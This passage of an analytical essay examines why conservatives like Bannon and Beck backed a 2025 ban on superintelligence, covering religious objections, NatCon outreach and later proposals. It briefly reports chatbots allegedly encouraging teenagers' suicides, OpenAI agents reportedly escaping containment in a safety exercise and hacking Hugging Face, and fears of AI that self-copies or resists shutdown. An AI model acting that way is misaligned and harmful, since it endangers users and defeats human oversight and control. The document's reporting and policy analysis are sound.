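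Hawley relies most on the companies' conduct. Meta chose its guidelines, so they are evidence of what a company will permit to keep users engaged. The deaths of Raine and Setzer, if their parents are right, also involved failures of control, since no company wants its product to encourage a customer's suicide. These failures bear more directly on the statement, because its signers want proof that people can control superintelligence, and a developer that cannot reliably control a chatbot's conversations with a teenager is poorly placed to provide it.

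Still, a company can correct or withdraw a chatbot. In the autumn of 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Bannon argued that superhuman AI had to be stopped in advance because it could not be undone, and no chatbot case is evidence for that. Bad conduct by itself supports Hawley's remedies better than it supports a prohibition. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted companies to pay for the damage their products did either way.

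The forecast that present harms will grow supports a ban more strongly for jobs than for children. Superintelligence, as the preamble defines it, could do almost any desk job, and the Future of Life Institute lists economic obsolescence among the preamble's concerns but does not mention children. But Amodei's forecast does not depend on superintelligence, and employers could automate much office work with systems well short of it. A ban would protect the jobs that AI became able to do last, but the young workers Bannon worries about are the first to be affected. The forecast supports a ban even less for children, because an AI companion could do great harm if it were only as persuasive as a skilled human manipulator.

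Fears for jobs and children also appeal to voters who have never thought about superintelligence. None of the five speakers gives this appeal as a reason for raising these fears, but others have noticed it. Stokes wrote that populists bring up jobs, water and electricity mainly to weaken the technology billionaires. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with AI safety campaigners, a commenter on a repost of Hawley's speech conceded that Hawley might not be very "tuned into" extinction risk but thought alliances with people like him could help slow reckless development. Wide appeal can win a campaign allies, but it doesn't show that a ban would help workers or children.

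Fear for jobs cannot by itself explain why conservatives who did not sign the pause letter in March 2023 signed the 2025 call, because the letter and Johnnie Moore had both raised that fear the same month. Most of the public record of harm to children came later. In March 2023 ChatGPT was four months old, and no bereaved parent had yet testified to the Senate about a chatbot. By October 2025 a conservative could believe that AI had already hurt families, but Beck gave a different reason for signing and Bannon gave none.

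## What part does religious belief play?

Fears for jobs and children lead mostly to rules for AI products already on sale. A religious believer can object to superintelligence itself, even if it worked perfectly, by arguing that people have no right to build it. Bannon argues this way, and Beck sometimes comes close. But the argument fits a permanent ban better than the conditional one they signed. Bannon also held these beliefs before 2023, so they do not explain why he signed in 2025 and apparently not earlier.

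Populist broadcasters and writers often combine four claims: that building a godlike machine is idolatry, that transhumanism rejects God-given human nature, that the pursuit of endless life is a rival faith, and that AI may be a channel for demons.

### Altman and the machine god

Idolatry is the worship of something other than God, typically something people have made. On launch day, Beck told Tegmark, without giving a source, that Sam Altman "believes he's creating God". This is close to an accusation of idolatry, though Beck did not use the word.

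Others were more explicit. In an endorsement printed with Joe Allen's book *Dark Aeon*, the writer James Poulos accused technologists of racing to replace humanity and reality with "simulated gods". Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, interviewed Altman in September 2025, about six weeks before the launch. Pirate Wires (2025) reported that the interview spread largely because Carlson questioned Altman about the death of an OpenAI researcher. But Carlson also pressed him on the moral framework behind his products, and suggested that AI is in effect a religion because people look to it for guidance as they would to a higher power. In November Carlson's network released this part under a title of its own, *Sam Altman’s Dystopian Vision to Replace God With AI* (2025), which does not quote Altman. Carlson's point concerns how people use today's chatbots, which the statement would not prohibit.

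Tegmark answered Beck's remark by quoting Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge*, which does not support the remark and mentions neither God nor eternal life. Altman argued that people and machines had already begun to merge, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He expected superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". It might involve electrodes in the brain, or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Without a merge, people might turn out to be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

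*MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, The Blaze's write-up of Beck's interview, described Altman as determined to see superintelligence happen "at any cost". Altman sounded more resigned in the essay, where he thought that probably nobody could stop the process and ended by asking for worldwide coordination. By July 2026, The Nation (2026) reported, Altman was writing that his company wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them", which is close to Beck's distinction between a tool and a master.

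Religious conservatives can still find plenty to object to in *The Merge*, where Altman wrote that humans would be the first species "to design our own descendants". Anyone who thinks God designed humanity will probably recoil from that.

### Human nature as God's work

Rachel Bovard made a fuller version of this objection in her opening speech at NatCon in September 2025. She is a vice president of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Washington organisation that supports conservative activists and officials. She traced transhumanism to the Book of Genesis, where the serpent promises Eve that she will not die and will be like the gods. She described genetic enhancement as the "eugenics, child sacrifice, and euthanasia" of the past, now backed by venture capital.

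Bovard said, "Human dignity is not a problem to be solved." She accepted that people are flawed, but she saw the flaw as sin and believed Christ's death had already provided the remedy. On this view, a technologist who promises to perfect humanity is tampering with God's work and offering a false salvation.

Bovard did not conclude that anyone should stop AI. She told the conference that conservatives should not "cower in a Luddite crouch" and that America should stay ahead of its adversaries. She later told Jon Stokes, who also interviewed Bannon for the same Blaze Media article, that AI was completely welcome as a tool to supplement human flourishing. She does not appear among the statement's prominent signers. Limits on altering human bodies would address her concern more directly than a ban on superintelligence, because superintelligence might never alter anyone's body.

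Hawley made the argument political at the same conference. He said transhumanists wanted to overcome "common limits, common weaknesses, common lives", and therefore to replace common people (Adams, 2025, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*).

Bannon's religious objection goes further than Bovard's or Hawley's. He told Stokes that people are in the image and likeness of God because the Holy Spirit is within them, and added, "And now this is man doing it." He seems to object to making a mind at all, so he would presumably reject even an obedient superintelligence that nobody merged with. He has also accused transhumanists of blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, a sin that Jesus calls unforgivable in the Gospels.

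Some conservatives think their movement exaggerates the importance of transhumanism. A writer for The American Conservative called it "a fringe notion" and argued that Hawley and others wanted a new enemy to replace communism. Few people call themselves transhumanists, but the idea of merging with machines has supporters well beyond the fringe. Altman wrote approvingly about it while he was working on OpenAI.

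### The search for endless life

Christians believe that God gives eternal life through the resurrection of the dead. A technologist who hopes to escape death by copying his mind into a computer wants something similar without God, so critics describe transhumanism as a competing religion. Bannon made this accusation in June 2025, when he listed money, power and eternal life among the AI executives' motives.

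Allen told The Federalist in August 2023 that Bannon had contacted him about two and a half years earlier, after reading his article on transhumanism and the hope of digital immortality. Bannon put him on *War Room* and then offered him a full-time job. This was almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In *Dark Aeon*, Allen (2023) calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". His publisher presents Sophia, a well-known humanoid robot, as the symbol of "a rising techno-religion". Sophia is also the name of a divine being, or aeon, in the myths of Gnosticism, a group of early religious movements. She falls from grace, and her error leads to the creation of a flawed world. In a passage that Emily Jashinsky read on the podcast, Allen wrote that technologists want to put wires in people's skulls, rewrite their DNA and grow babies in artificial wombs. He wrote that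 they are ready to create heaven on earth, even if it looks like hell to most people.

Allen is more cautious elsewhere. He told Jashinsky that transhumanists have many different visions of the future, which makes it harder to treat them as one faith. He also writes of "good people constructing a digital abomination", whereas Bannon thinks the builders' motives are corrupt. The biggest fear Allen described to Jashinsky was a secular one, that children would never master the skills that have kept civilisation going, would come to depend on machines for nearly everything, and would be helpless if the machines failed.

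Some technologists do hope to live forever. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist whom Allen names, has written about it for decades. Bannon's case against Musk, Altman and Amodei is weaker. In the remarks Salon quoted, he cited nothing they had said about wanting eternal life. His charge is also about motive, so it would not apply to a company that built superintelligence purely for profit.

### Musk's demon and Bannon's

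Musk supplied the best-known religious image in the debate, but he used it to make a point about control. At an MIT symposium in October 2014 he said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He then described the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but can't (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like summoning the demon*). Just before mentioning the demon, he had suggested regulation, perhaps at the international level, according to the fuller quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks.

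Musk's critics on the right have since held the remark against him. Salon reported that they also brought up his old profile picture, in which he wore armour with a sigil of Baphomet, a goat-headed occult figure.

Bannon took up the phrase in his December 2025 interview with Stokes, saying that people were summoning the demon "in a very primal way". Stokes thought Bannon meant the same danger that atheists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky warn about, an alien superintelligence without feelings or morals. Bannon did not tell Stokes that a spirit would inhabit the machine, so his demon may be a metaphor like Musk's, though one based much more on theology.

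Bovard sounds more literal. She told Stokes that materialists, who believe that only the physical world exists, "never understand the portals that you could be opening". She was drawing on an idea she associates with Catholic and Orthodox tradition, that in certain "thin places" very little separates people from the divine or from evil. She was worried about the chatbots people already use, and Stokes's article gives no example of one opening such a portal.

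Stokes is a Christian who believes in supernatural evil, but talk of summoning a superintelligent demon reminds him of boys telling ghost stories round a campfire. He partly agrees with Bovard about chatbots, though his explanation requires no demons. An AI model starts out as random numbers, and training imposes order on them. Users can still reach regions that training left chaotic, as when early image generators often drew bodies with too many limbs. They can also come across the darker human writing that the model absorbed. If Bovard is right about the danger, it is already present, and a ban on superintelligence would not remove it.

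### A permanent wrong and a conditional ban

Musk's meaning fits the statement well, because the objection disappears if someone can prove that the demon will stay under control. Bannon's theological objection would remain, because if making a mind in God's place is blasphemy, neither better engineering nor public support can make it acceptable. Public support does not excuse idolatry in the Book of Exodus, where the people themselves ask for the golden calf.

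The comments that Hardin collected for the launch differ on whether superintelligence could ever be acceptable. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical signers, called creating it "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", but he was describing machines "that nobody knows how to control", so his objection might weaken if somebody learned to control them. Walter Kim, the other evangelical, warned against racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters". Mark Beall spoke of "human hubris" only in connection with superintelligence that lacked proper safeguards. Yoshua Bengio discussed what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he treated it as something people might rightly build.

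Glenn Beck read both conditions aloud twice and objected to neither. That fits his main stated reason for signing, a fear that AI will become the master, because proof of lasting control would address that fear. His lack of objection is harder to reconcile with his horror at people who want to meet a God of their own making.

No signer appears to have explained publicly how something wrong in itself could become permissible once scientists and voters agreed. The closest parallel is Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to thezvi, Soares would have written a different statement but signed because he did not want to split over small differences. A religious signer could reason the same way, though Soares's own concern is extinction rather than blasphemy.

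The wording of the Future of Life Institute's statement also allows people who think superintelligence is always wrong to sign honestly. It calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" the two conditions hold, but does not oblige anyone to lift the ban afterwards. Such a signer could then campaign to make sure the public never agrees.

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Four months earlier, Bannon had told Axios that the country needed mandatory testing and government approval of AI, which implies that some models would pass. He was talking about powerful AI in general, so this does not show that he would accept superintelligence. Still, he was asking for testing and approval rather than the permanent ban that his theology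 most plainly supports.

### Beliefs older than the signatures

Bannon hired Allen in about 2021, so his religious objections almost certainly predate FLI's pause letter. Beck's record is thinner and less religious. The Glenn Beck Program's *The MAJOR CRISIS hidden within OpenAI's Sam Altman drama* covers his reaction in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within a week. Beck suspected something more sinister than a business quarrel and pointed to Q*, a project that some OpenAI researchers reportedly thought could threaten human existence. According to Blaze Media, he told his audience in July 2025 that Grok 4 had made the matter urgent. Both times, news of a more capable system alarmed him, and he did not appeal to doctrine.

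An unchanged belief cannot by itself explain a change in behaviour, but religious arguments about AI reached a larger audience on the right shortly before the launch. According to the Daily Signal, earlier NatCon debates on technology were about censorship, economic concentration and American culture. In September 2025 Bovard opened the conference with an attack on transhumanism, and WORLD reported that Hawley and several other speakers also denounced it. Carlson's interview with Altman came out the same month. By October, a conservative could therefore see opposition to superintelligence as part of a defence of human dignity that prominent people in the movement had already taken up. That may have made signing easier, though neither Bannon nor Beck has said so.

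## How did campaigners reach conservatives?

By the summer of 2025 many American conservatives distrusted the AI companies, and some thought that building superintelligence at all was blasphemous. But the statement Bannon and Beck signed came from outside their movement, and it is unclear how it reached them. Campaigners against superintelligence had been appearing in right-wing media for months. One of them, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, made his case to conservatives in person that September and published the speech, so his attempt is the best documented.

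### Contacts before the launch

Max Tegmark was talking to conservative audiences at least four months before the launch. The right-leaning Epoch Times released an interview with him, *Max Tegmark* (2025), on its video channel on 3 June. He said people were much closer to working out how to build such systems than how to control them.

Glenn Beck's launch-day interview with Tegmark contains signs of earlier contact besides the past conversation Beck mentioned. Beck told Tegmark he had been a fan for a very long time. Tegmark later said an alien invasion would unite people in the same way, "just like you said from the beginning", but Beck had not mentioned aliens up to that point in the rough published transcript. Beck had compared Grok 4 to an alien life form in July, so Tegmark may have followed his programme or heard the comparison from him privately. Tristan Harris, Beck's guest that summer,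 could have introduced them, but there is no evidence that he did.

Bannon's most likely link to the campaigners was Joe Allen, his transhumanism editor. Allen interviewed Miller around the time of the September conference and had recently interviewed Nate Soares. FLI also knew how useful Bannon's audience could be, since FLI's Jason Van Beek had said that Bannon played a part in the July vote. Allen or Van Beek could have brought Bannon the statement, though neither is known to have done so.

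The launch press release named both men, so FLI must have had their agreement beforehand. It is unclear who approached them, when, or whether either asked for changes to the text. It is also unclear how many other conservatives FLI asked, or how many refused.

Some campaigners were conservatives themselves. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist, ran the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that advocates a cautious approach to AI. He told Woolf that unease on the right was fundamentally about "man's place in the cosmos" and the belief that God gave people a special position that nothing else should take. Mark Beall, who signed the statement, did similar work at the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group.

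It is also unclear how much FLI spent on reaching conservatives before October 2025. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives a figure of $8 million for advertising in a later campaign aimed at both left and right. That campaign cannot explain the signatures, because it grew out of a private meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, which the summary misdates to 2025.

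### The AI panel at NatCon

By Miller's account, about 1,200 people registered for the September 2025 National Conservatism Conference, including many Trump administration staff. The speakers included Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director. Josh Hawley and Rachel Bovard attacked transhumanism in their speeches, and Mike Benz, a campaigner against online censorship, spoke about censorship by AI.

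Miller spoke on the first day, in a session called "AI and the American Soul". The other panellists were Wynton Hall of Breitbart, Spencer Klavan and Jeffrey Tucker. The session was in a breakout room, so most conference attendees probably did not hear it.

Miller belonged to both groups he was trying to connect, conservatives and people worried about AI. He teaches psychology at the University of New Mexico and told the audience that he was a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He had worked on neural networks as a graduate student and had been warning about AI for about ten years.

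Later that day, Miller sat in the audience in the same room as Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller then took the microphone and told him that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". The Verge opened its report on the conference with this exchange, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, reposted the report as *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025).

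Sankar had little support at the conference. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, included longer excerpts from The Verge's report under the title *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. The speakers disagreed about whether AI could do any good, but nearly all distrusted the industry. Michael Toscano, who runs a technology project for conservative families, said the government was asking people to give up a happier future for their children to beat China. He also suggested working with labour unions, which conservatives have usually opposed.

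In his closing remarks, Bannon granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides", but called its dangers a "bottomless pit" that nobody understood. He said he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. The crowd applauded. It is not known whether he had heard Miller's talk.

### Five things superintelligence would ruin

Miller soon posted the text of his talk on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). He argued that superintelligence would ruin five things national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

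He began by speaking briefly about the risk of extinction. He said that nobody knows how today's systems work inside and that the heads of the leading companies had themselves warned of extinction. He put the chance of doom at well over 50 percent. He then moved on because, he said, many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, which they found too speculative or too distant. For the rest of the talk, he assumed that humanity survived and that the industry got everything it wanted.

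This was probably a sensible choice. The Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who now work on AI safety, has found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Miller also answered listeners who trusted engineers to keep AI under control, by arguing that even a well-behaved superintelligence would be ruinous.

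Miller said students were already using AI to cheat, and that he had gone back to pencil-and-paper tests. He was more worried about superintelligent tutors, because AI companies would choose the values these tutors taught. He expected those values to be leftist, secular and globalist.

Miller's argument about work went further than Hawley's. He said superintelligence would take every existing job, and then any new ones, because it could learn them faster than people could. AI companies would earn nearly all the income, and their taxes would fund a universal welfare state, which he estimated would cost $20 trillion a year. He doubted the companies would keep paying. He also said husbands would stop being breadwinners and every child would in effect become "a ward of the state".

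Miller argued that marriage would suffer because artificial partners would be so attentive and charming that no human could compete. He had a stake in the subject as chief science adviser to Keeper, a matchmaking company that uses AI. He defended its product as narrow AI, built for one task, and said the company did not aim to build superintelligence.

On religion, he said most American AI developers were atheists who had replaced God with a machine they expected to be all-knowing and all-powerful. He called it a "sand-god", because silicon chips come from sand.

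Cheating, artificial partners and the harms to children do not depend on superintelligence. Miller's argument about permanent unemployment fits a ban on it better, because such unemployment would require machines that can do everything.

### Immigration and China

Miller's most pointed appeal to this audience compared superintelligence with immigration. He said national conservatives believe in borders, yet many officials who wanted to keep out foreigners were ignoring the country's "digital borders". He warned that a few superintelligent systems could copy themselves into billions. They would take people's jobs, he said, but would not be American, Christian or Jewish, would not marry or have families, and "won't assimilate".

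His listeners already feared newcomers who arrive in large numbers and do not share the nation's loyalties. He was asking them to extend that fear to AI, which they had not thought of as a newcomer. The comparison also made AI a question of sovereignty, and this audience did not object to strong government on such questions.

The comparison between AI and immigration does not hold up very well. Immigrants are people, and most of them work, raise families and adopt the habits of the country they live in. They also come from abroad, whereas American companies would be building these systems at home, so the government would have to restrain its own citizens' businesses rather than control a border. And if the problem is that AI will not assimilate, a company could offer to train one that is patriotic and devout. Miller would not have accepted that solution, but some of his listeners might.

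Miller also had to answer the many people who expect China to build superintelligence first if America stops. He said the two countries were "racing off a cliff", not up a mountain towards world power, and that each would stop for its own sake once both understood this. Tegmark made much the same argument to Beck in October. He distinguished a race for dominance, which he said America should try to win, from a "suicide race" to build something neither country could control. He reminded Beck that the United States and the Soviet Union had competed for decades without starting a nuclear war, and said this had not required trust because both knew what such a war would do.

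Both men assume that Chinese leaders would come to see superintelligence as uncontrollable. If those leaders thought they could control it, they would still have a reason to race to build it.

Miller wanted laws and treaties to immediately end all development of superintelligence worldwide. He gave no conditions for starting again, so his demand went further than the October statement. He also wanted people to shun anyone who tried to build it, as traitors to the nation and apostates from the faith.

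### Objections from AI safety advocates

This last demand troubled some people on Miller's own side. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong contributor, wrote that he had expected to approve strongly of an appeal to conservatives in language they valued. But he thought much of the talk demonised everyone connected with building AI, including many who work on making it safe. Miller had counted "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among the believers in the new false religion. Sotala feared that anyone the talk persuaded would stop listening to the people who best understood the problem.

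geoffreymiller replied that regulation and treaties were not enough, and that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have". He saw no prospect of technical safety research slowing the industry down, and thought companies often used it to look responsible. That explains why he wanted stigma, but it does not meet Sotala's worry. Miller had cited Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton earlier in the talk as authorities on extinction, so he needed his audience to trust some AI researchers.

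The discussion of The Verge's excerpts was more hostile, and Miller complained that people were judging a talk they had not read. A commenter called dr_s thought many of the complaints at NatCon amounted to annoyance that chatbots were not conservative, and that a company could settle them by building a conservative one. He also thought Trump's supporters were loyal to Trump above any principle, which gave the alliance a "single point of failure", and he would have trusted the Catholic Church more. Miller asked him how many Trump supporters he had talked to about AI safety.

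Bannon continued to oppose the administration's AI policy afterward, which partly contradicts dr_s. But he blamed Trump's advisers rather than Trump, so his loyalty did limit his opposition.

Others in the discussion asked what the two sides could do together. One critic argued that nationalists who want America out of the United Nations were unlikely to support international controls on computing power. Defenders of the alliance replied that allies need to agree only on the issue at hand, and one compared it to the American alliance with the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Nationalists would find a domestic ban easier to support than a treaty, but Miller's answer on China depends on both countries stopping.

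### Persuasion or recruitment?

Campaigners may have supplied the arguments that conservatives made. Beck's interview with Tegmark gives this some support, since Tegmark introduced both the complaint that nobody had consulted the public and the answer about China, and Beck agreed with both. Campaigners also used the same material as each other. At NatCon, Miller told Sankar that the industry saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, and in October Tegmark read Beck the passage from Sam Altman's essay that contains the term.

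In March 2026, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel gave a hostile version of this reading in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He attacked Humans First, a new group campaigning for public control of AI that Allen had left *War Room* to help start. Schachtel claimed that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good, had set up the group to infiltrate the right. He said they had worked with FLI to recruit Allen for his connection to Bannon. David Sacks shared the essay and called Humans First "a censorship power play". Musk called the essay "troubling", though he had been an early supporter of FLI.

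Schachtel was right that the group had outside help. One of its organisers confirmed to NBC News (*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*) that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money, which the group planned to repay from donations. The centre denied any secret scheme by effective altruists. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and he had a good case, since he had been attacking transhumanism on Bannon's programme since about 2021. Bannon also knew about the arrangement. According to Spitfire News, he told viewers that Allen had spent months working behind the scenes with "major players".

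The other reading is that campaigners found people who already agreed with them and gave them something to sign. This fits Bannon much better, because he was hostile to AI before the statement existed. The crowd that applauded Bannon at NatCon did not need Miller to make it suspicious of Silicon Valley either. Miller judged his own talk "pretty successful" because of the questions and press interest that followed, but these do not show that he changed anyone's mind. Beck falls between the two readings, because he already feared AI but was still undecided about the remedy that summer.

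Campaigners seem to have introduced the idea of a ban, since most conservatives who distrusted the companies had asked only for rules. The proposal to ban only superintelligence came from people like Tegmark and Miller, who had spent years thinking about that danger.

### The risk of a partisan cause

Some AI safety advocates fear that courting the right will make the issue partisan, leading Democrats to oppose limits on AI because Bannon supports them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion hoped AI could stay among the dangers that Americans of both parties still mostly oppose, such as chemical and biological weapons. He accepted alliances with conservatives on particular bills, provided campaigners kept saying they would work just as gladly with the left.

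Miller wrote in reply that most people in AI safety advocacy already leaned left and were ignoring potential allies while Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Avoiding conservatives would therefore not have made the cause neutral. Miller's own talk was also partisan. He ended it by accusing the industry's lobbyists of helping "our political enemies", which could only have worked with an audience from one party.

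FLI took more care to appeal to both parties, pairing Bannon and Beck with Susan Rice and keeping attacks on either party out of the text. In April 2026 its head of communications, Ben Cumming, was still promoting this range of supporters, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

Such a wide alliance also has drawbacks. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that the "almost impossibly broad" coalition against federal preemption of state AI laws is good at blocking things but hard to direct towards a positive goal. Some safety campaigners might want to give up state laws in exchange for a narrow federal law on AI safety, but most of the coalition's members, including child safety groups, unions and populists, would never agree to that.

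Some on the left also have doubts. Spitfire News reported on a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church where all three speakers had a background in left-wing organising, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The reporter objected that progressives may help pass AI laws and then have little say in how Republican officials enforce them.

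## What policies have the signers backed since?

Bannon and Beck both endorsed a ban on superintelligence again in March 2026, when FLI included one in a longer list of principles. Separately, Beck called for the Constitution to deny AI legal rights, and Bannon called for the government to test and approve powerful AI systems and to cut China off from American technology. His later proposals fall short of the prohibition he signed, though some would apply to AI that companies are already building.

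### Beck's amendment against AI personhood

In December 2025 Beck wrote a constitutional amendment called "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood", which Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) set out clause by clause. Under it, no AI could count as a person in federal or state law, whatever its abilities. AI would have no civil rights or constitutional protections and could not sue or be sued. Congress and the states would share the power to enforce the amendment. It would not stop anyone from using AI in commerce, science, education, defence or other lawful activities.

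Beck's motive was the fear of losing control that he had expressed on launch day. He predicted that AI companies would soon argue for giving AI civil rights, "because if it has civil rights, no one can shut it down". He thought AI might even get the vote.

The amendment would protect people's legal right to switch a machine off, but it would not ensure that they could switch off an AI that had escaped human control. It also would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, although Beck described it in the same broadcast as the next and final step.

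Beck's proposal is stricter than the statement in one respect. Three-quarters of the states must ratify a constitutional amendment, and only another amendment can repeal it. Beck also named no conditions under which AI could earn rights later. The amendment therefore avoids the difficulty that the statement's two conditions create for someone who believes God gave human beings a unique status. It also suits small-government conservatives because it needs no new agency and lets the states share in enforcement.

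But the amendment has gaps. Corporations would remain legal persons, so an AI that managed a company could still act through it. Blaze Media's staff pointed out that the amendment does not address the merging of people and machines. Beck asked whether someone with a brain implant that connects to AI would be "AI" or a person, and his text does not settle the question.

In March 2026 a bipartisan group of Minnesota legislators proposed a similar measure on a smaller scale, an amendment to the state's constitution that would deny free-speech rights to AI agents, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*. Critics objected that the ban might also restrict people who use AI tools to express themselves. Beck's wording could raise the same problem. There is no sign that he was involved in the Minnesota proposal.

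Beck has also opposed public ownership of AI companies. By June 2026 Bernie Sanders had proposed that the federal government take half the ownership of the biggest ones. Beck called this Sanders's worst idea ever and warned that it could lead to disaster, according to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan*. His opposition is consistent with signing the statement, since a prohibition would keep everyone, including the government, from having superintelligence, whereas public ownership would make officials partners in building it.

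### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site summarising The Verge's reporting. They included pro-Trump commentators and left-wing organisers who had once drafted Sanders to run for president, according to an excerpt of The Verge's article reposted by the Institute for Family Studies. It is unclear whether Bannon or Beck attended.

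FLI published the result on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles under five headings. Bannon, Beck, Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, Joe Allen, Geoffrey Miller and the advocacy group Humans First endorsed it. So did the American Federation of Teachers and a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labour unions.

The third principle repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with both of its conditions, but in slightly weaker wording. In October the signers required a scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", but in March they required a consensus only that it "can be". A scientist who thinks a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely, but expects the real companies to cut corners, could agree with the March wording but not the October wording.

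The October text also calls for a ban "not lifted before" the conditions hold, which leaves room to keep it permanently. The March text uses "until", which suggests that the ban ends once they are met. That suits a signer such as Bannon less well, since he seems to think the project is wrong in itself. FLI does not seem to have explained either change, and both may be unintentional.

Other principles begin to address questions the statement left open. They require powerful systems to have an off-switch. If it is not obvious that people can control a highly autonomous system, independent reviewers with the authority to prohibit the project must examine it before anyone develops it. Developers would be liable for defects and poor safety controls, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm. Another principle opposes legal personhood for AI, as Beck's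 amendment does, but also opposes designing AI that would deserve personhood.

The Declaration also rules out AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human involvement or resist being shut down. This ban has no conditions for lifting it, unlike the one on superintelligence, and it could apply much earlier. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that by September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic was citing AI's increasing ability to improve itself as a reason to slow down.

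Bannon and Beck had therefore signed a far more demanding programme than the 30-word statement, including the kind of regulator that the statement never mentioned. It is doubtful that this commits them to much. On its website, the Future of Life Institute introduces the principles in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* by saying that signatories "agree with the spirit of" them. Beck could agree with that spirit and still object to a new federal agency.

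### Approval before release

In May 2026 Humans First organised an open letter to Trump, which Bannon and about 60 others signed. The others included Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and about three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* adds that FLI's Jason Van Beek also signed and the group wanted Trump to act by executive order. There is no sign that Beck joined them.

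The signers asked for mandatory testing and government approval of "potentially dangerous" frontier (most advanced) AI systems before companies deploy them. They wanted the government to treat such systems as seriously as aircraft and nuclear technology. Axios reported that they were worried about AI that could already, or might soon, help design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Gizmodo quoted a longer list of dangers that also covered elections and the armed forces.

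This proposal would cover many more AI systems than the statement does. A model could help someone make a biological weapon without outperforming people at much else, and the signers wanted officials to be able to keep such a model off the market.

The proposal is weaker against superintelligence, though, because it applies only to deployment. A company could train a superintelligence and use it internally without approval, and people could lose control of it there. In July 2026, two months after the letter, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios. Those agents were not superintelligent, but the episode shows that a system can do harm before anyone submits it for approval. A ban on development avoids this problem in principle.

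The letter's signers also left out both of the statement's conditions, scientific consensus and the public's agreement, so government officials would decide alone. The signers complained about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, and a populist who trusts Trump may see a decision by his administration as the public's own. But a later president would inherit the same power, and conservatives who remember how the Biden administration dealt with social media companies have reason to consider that risk.

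Trump did not adopt the proposal. His order of 2 June set up only a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' cyberattack capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The pact he signed with AI companies in September was also voluntary, the Los Angeles Times reports in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

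### Bannon's programme in September 2026

On 15 September 2026 FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Bannon spoke straight after Senator Sanders and praised him for summarising the risks well. Both men attacked the power of technology billionaires, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law and Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Shepard and Birnbaum reported that he also preferred executive action to legislation, which he expected to be enormously complicated and slow.

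The next day NPR published the interview in which he suggested a regulator like the old Atomic Energy Commission. He wanted Trump to act immediately while Congress worked on permanent rules. NPR's journalists summarized his position as not wanting to halt American development, which fits what he said about taking time to set up a regulatory system.

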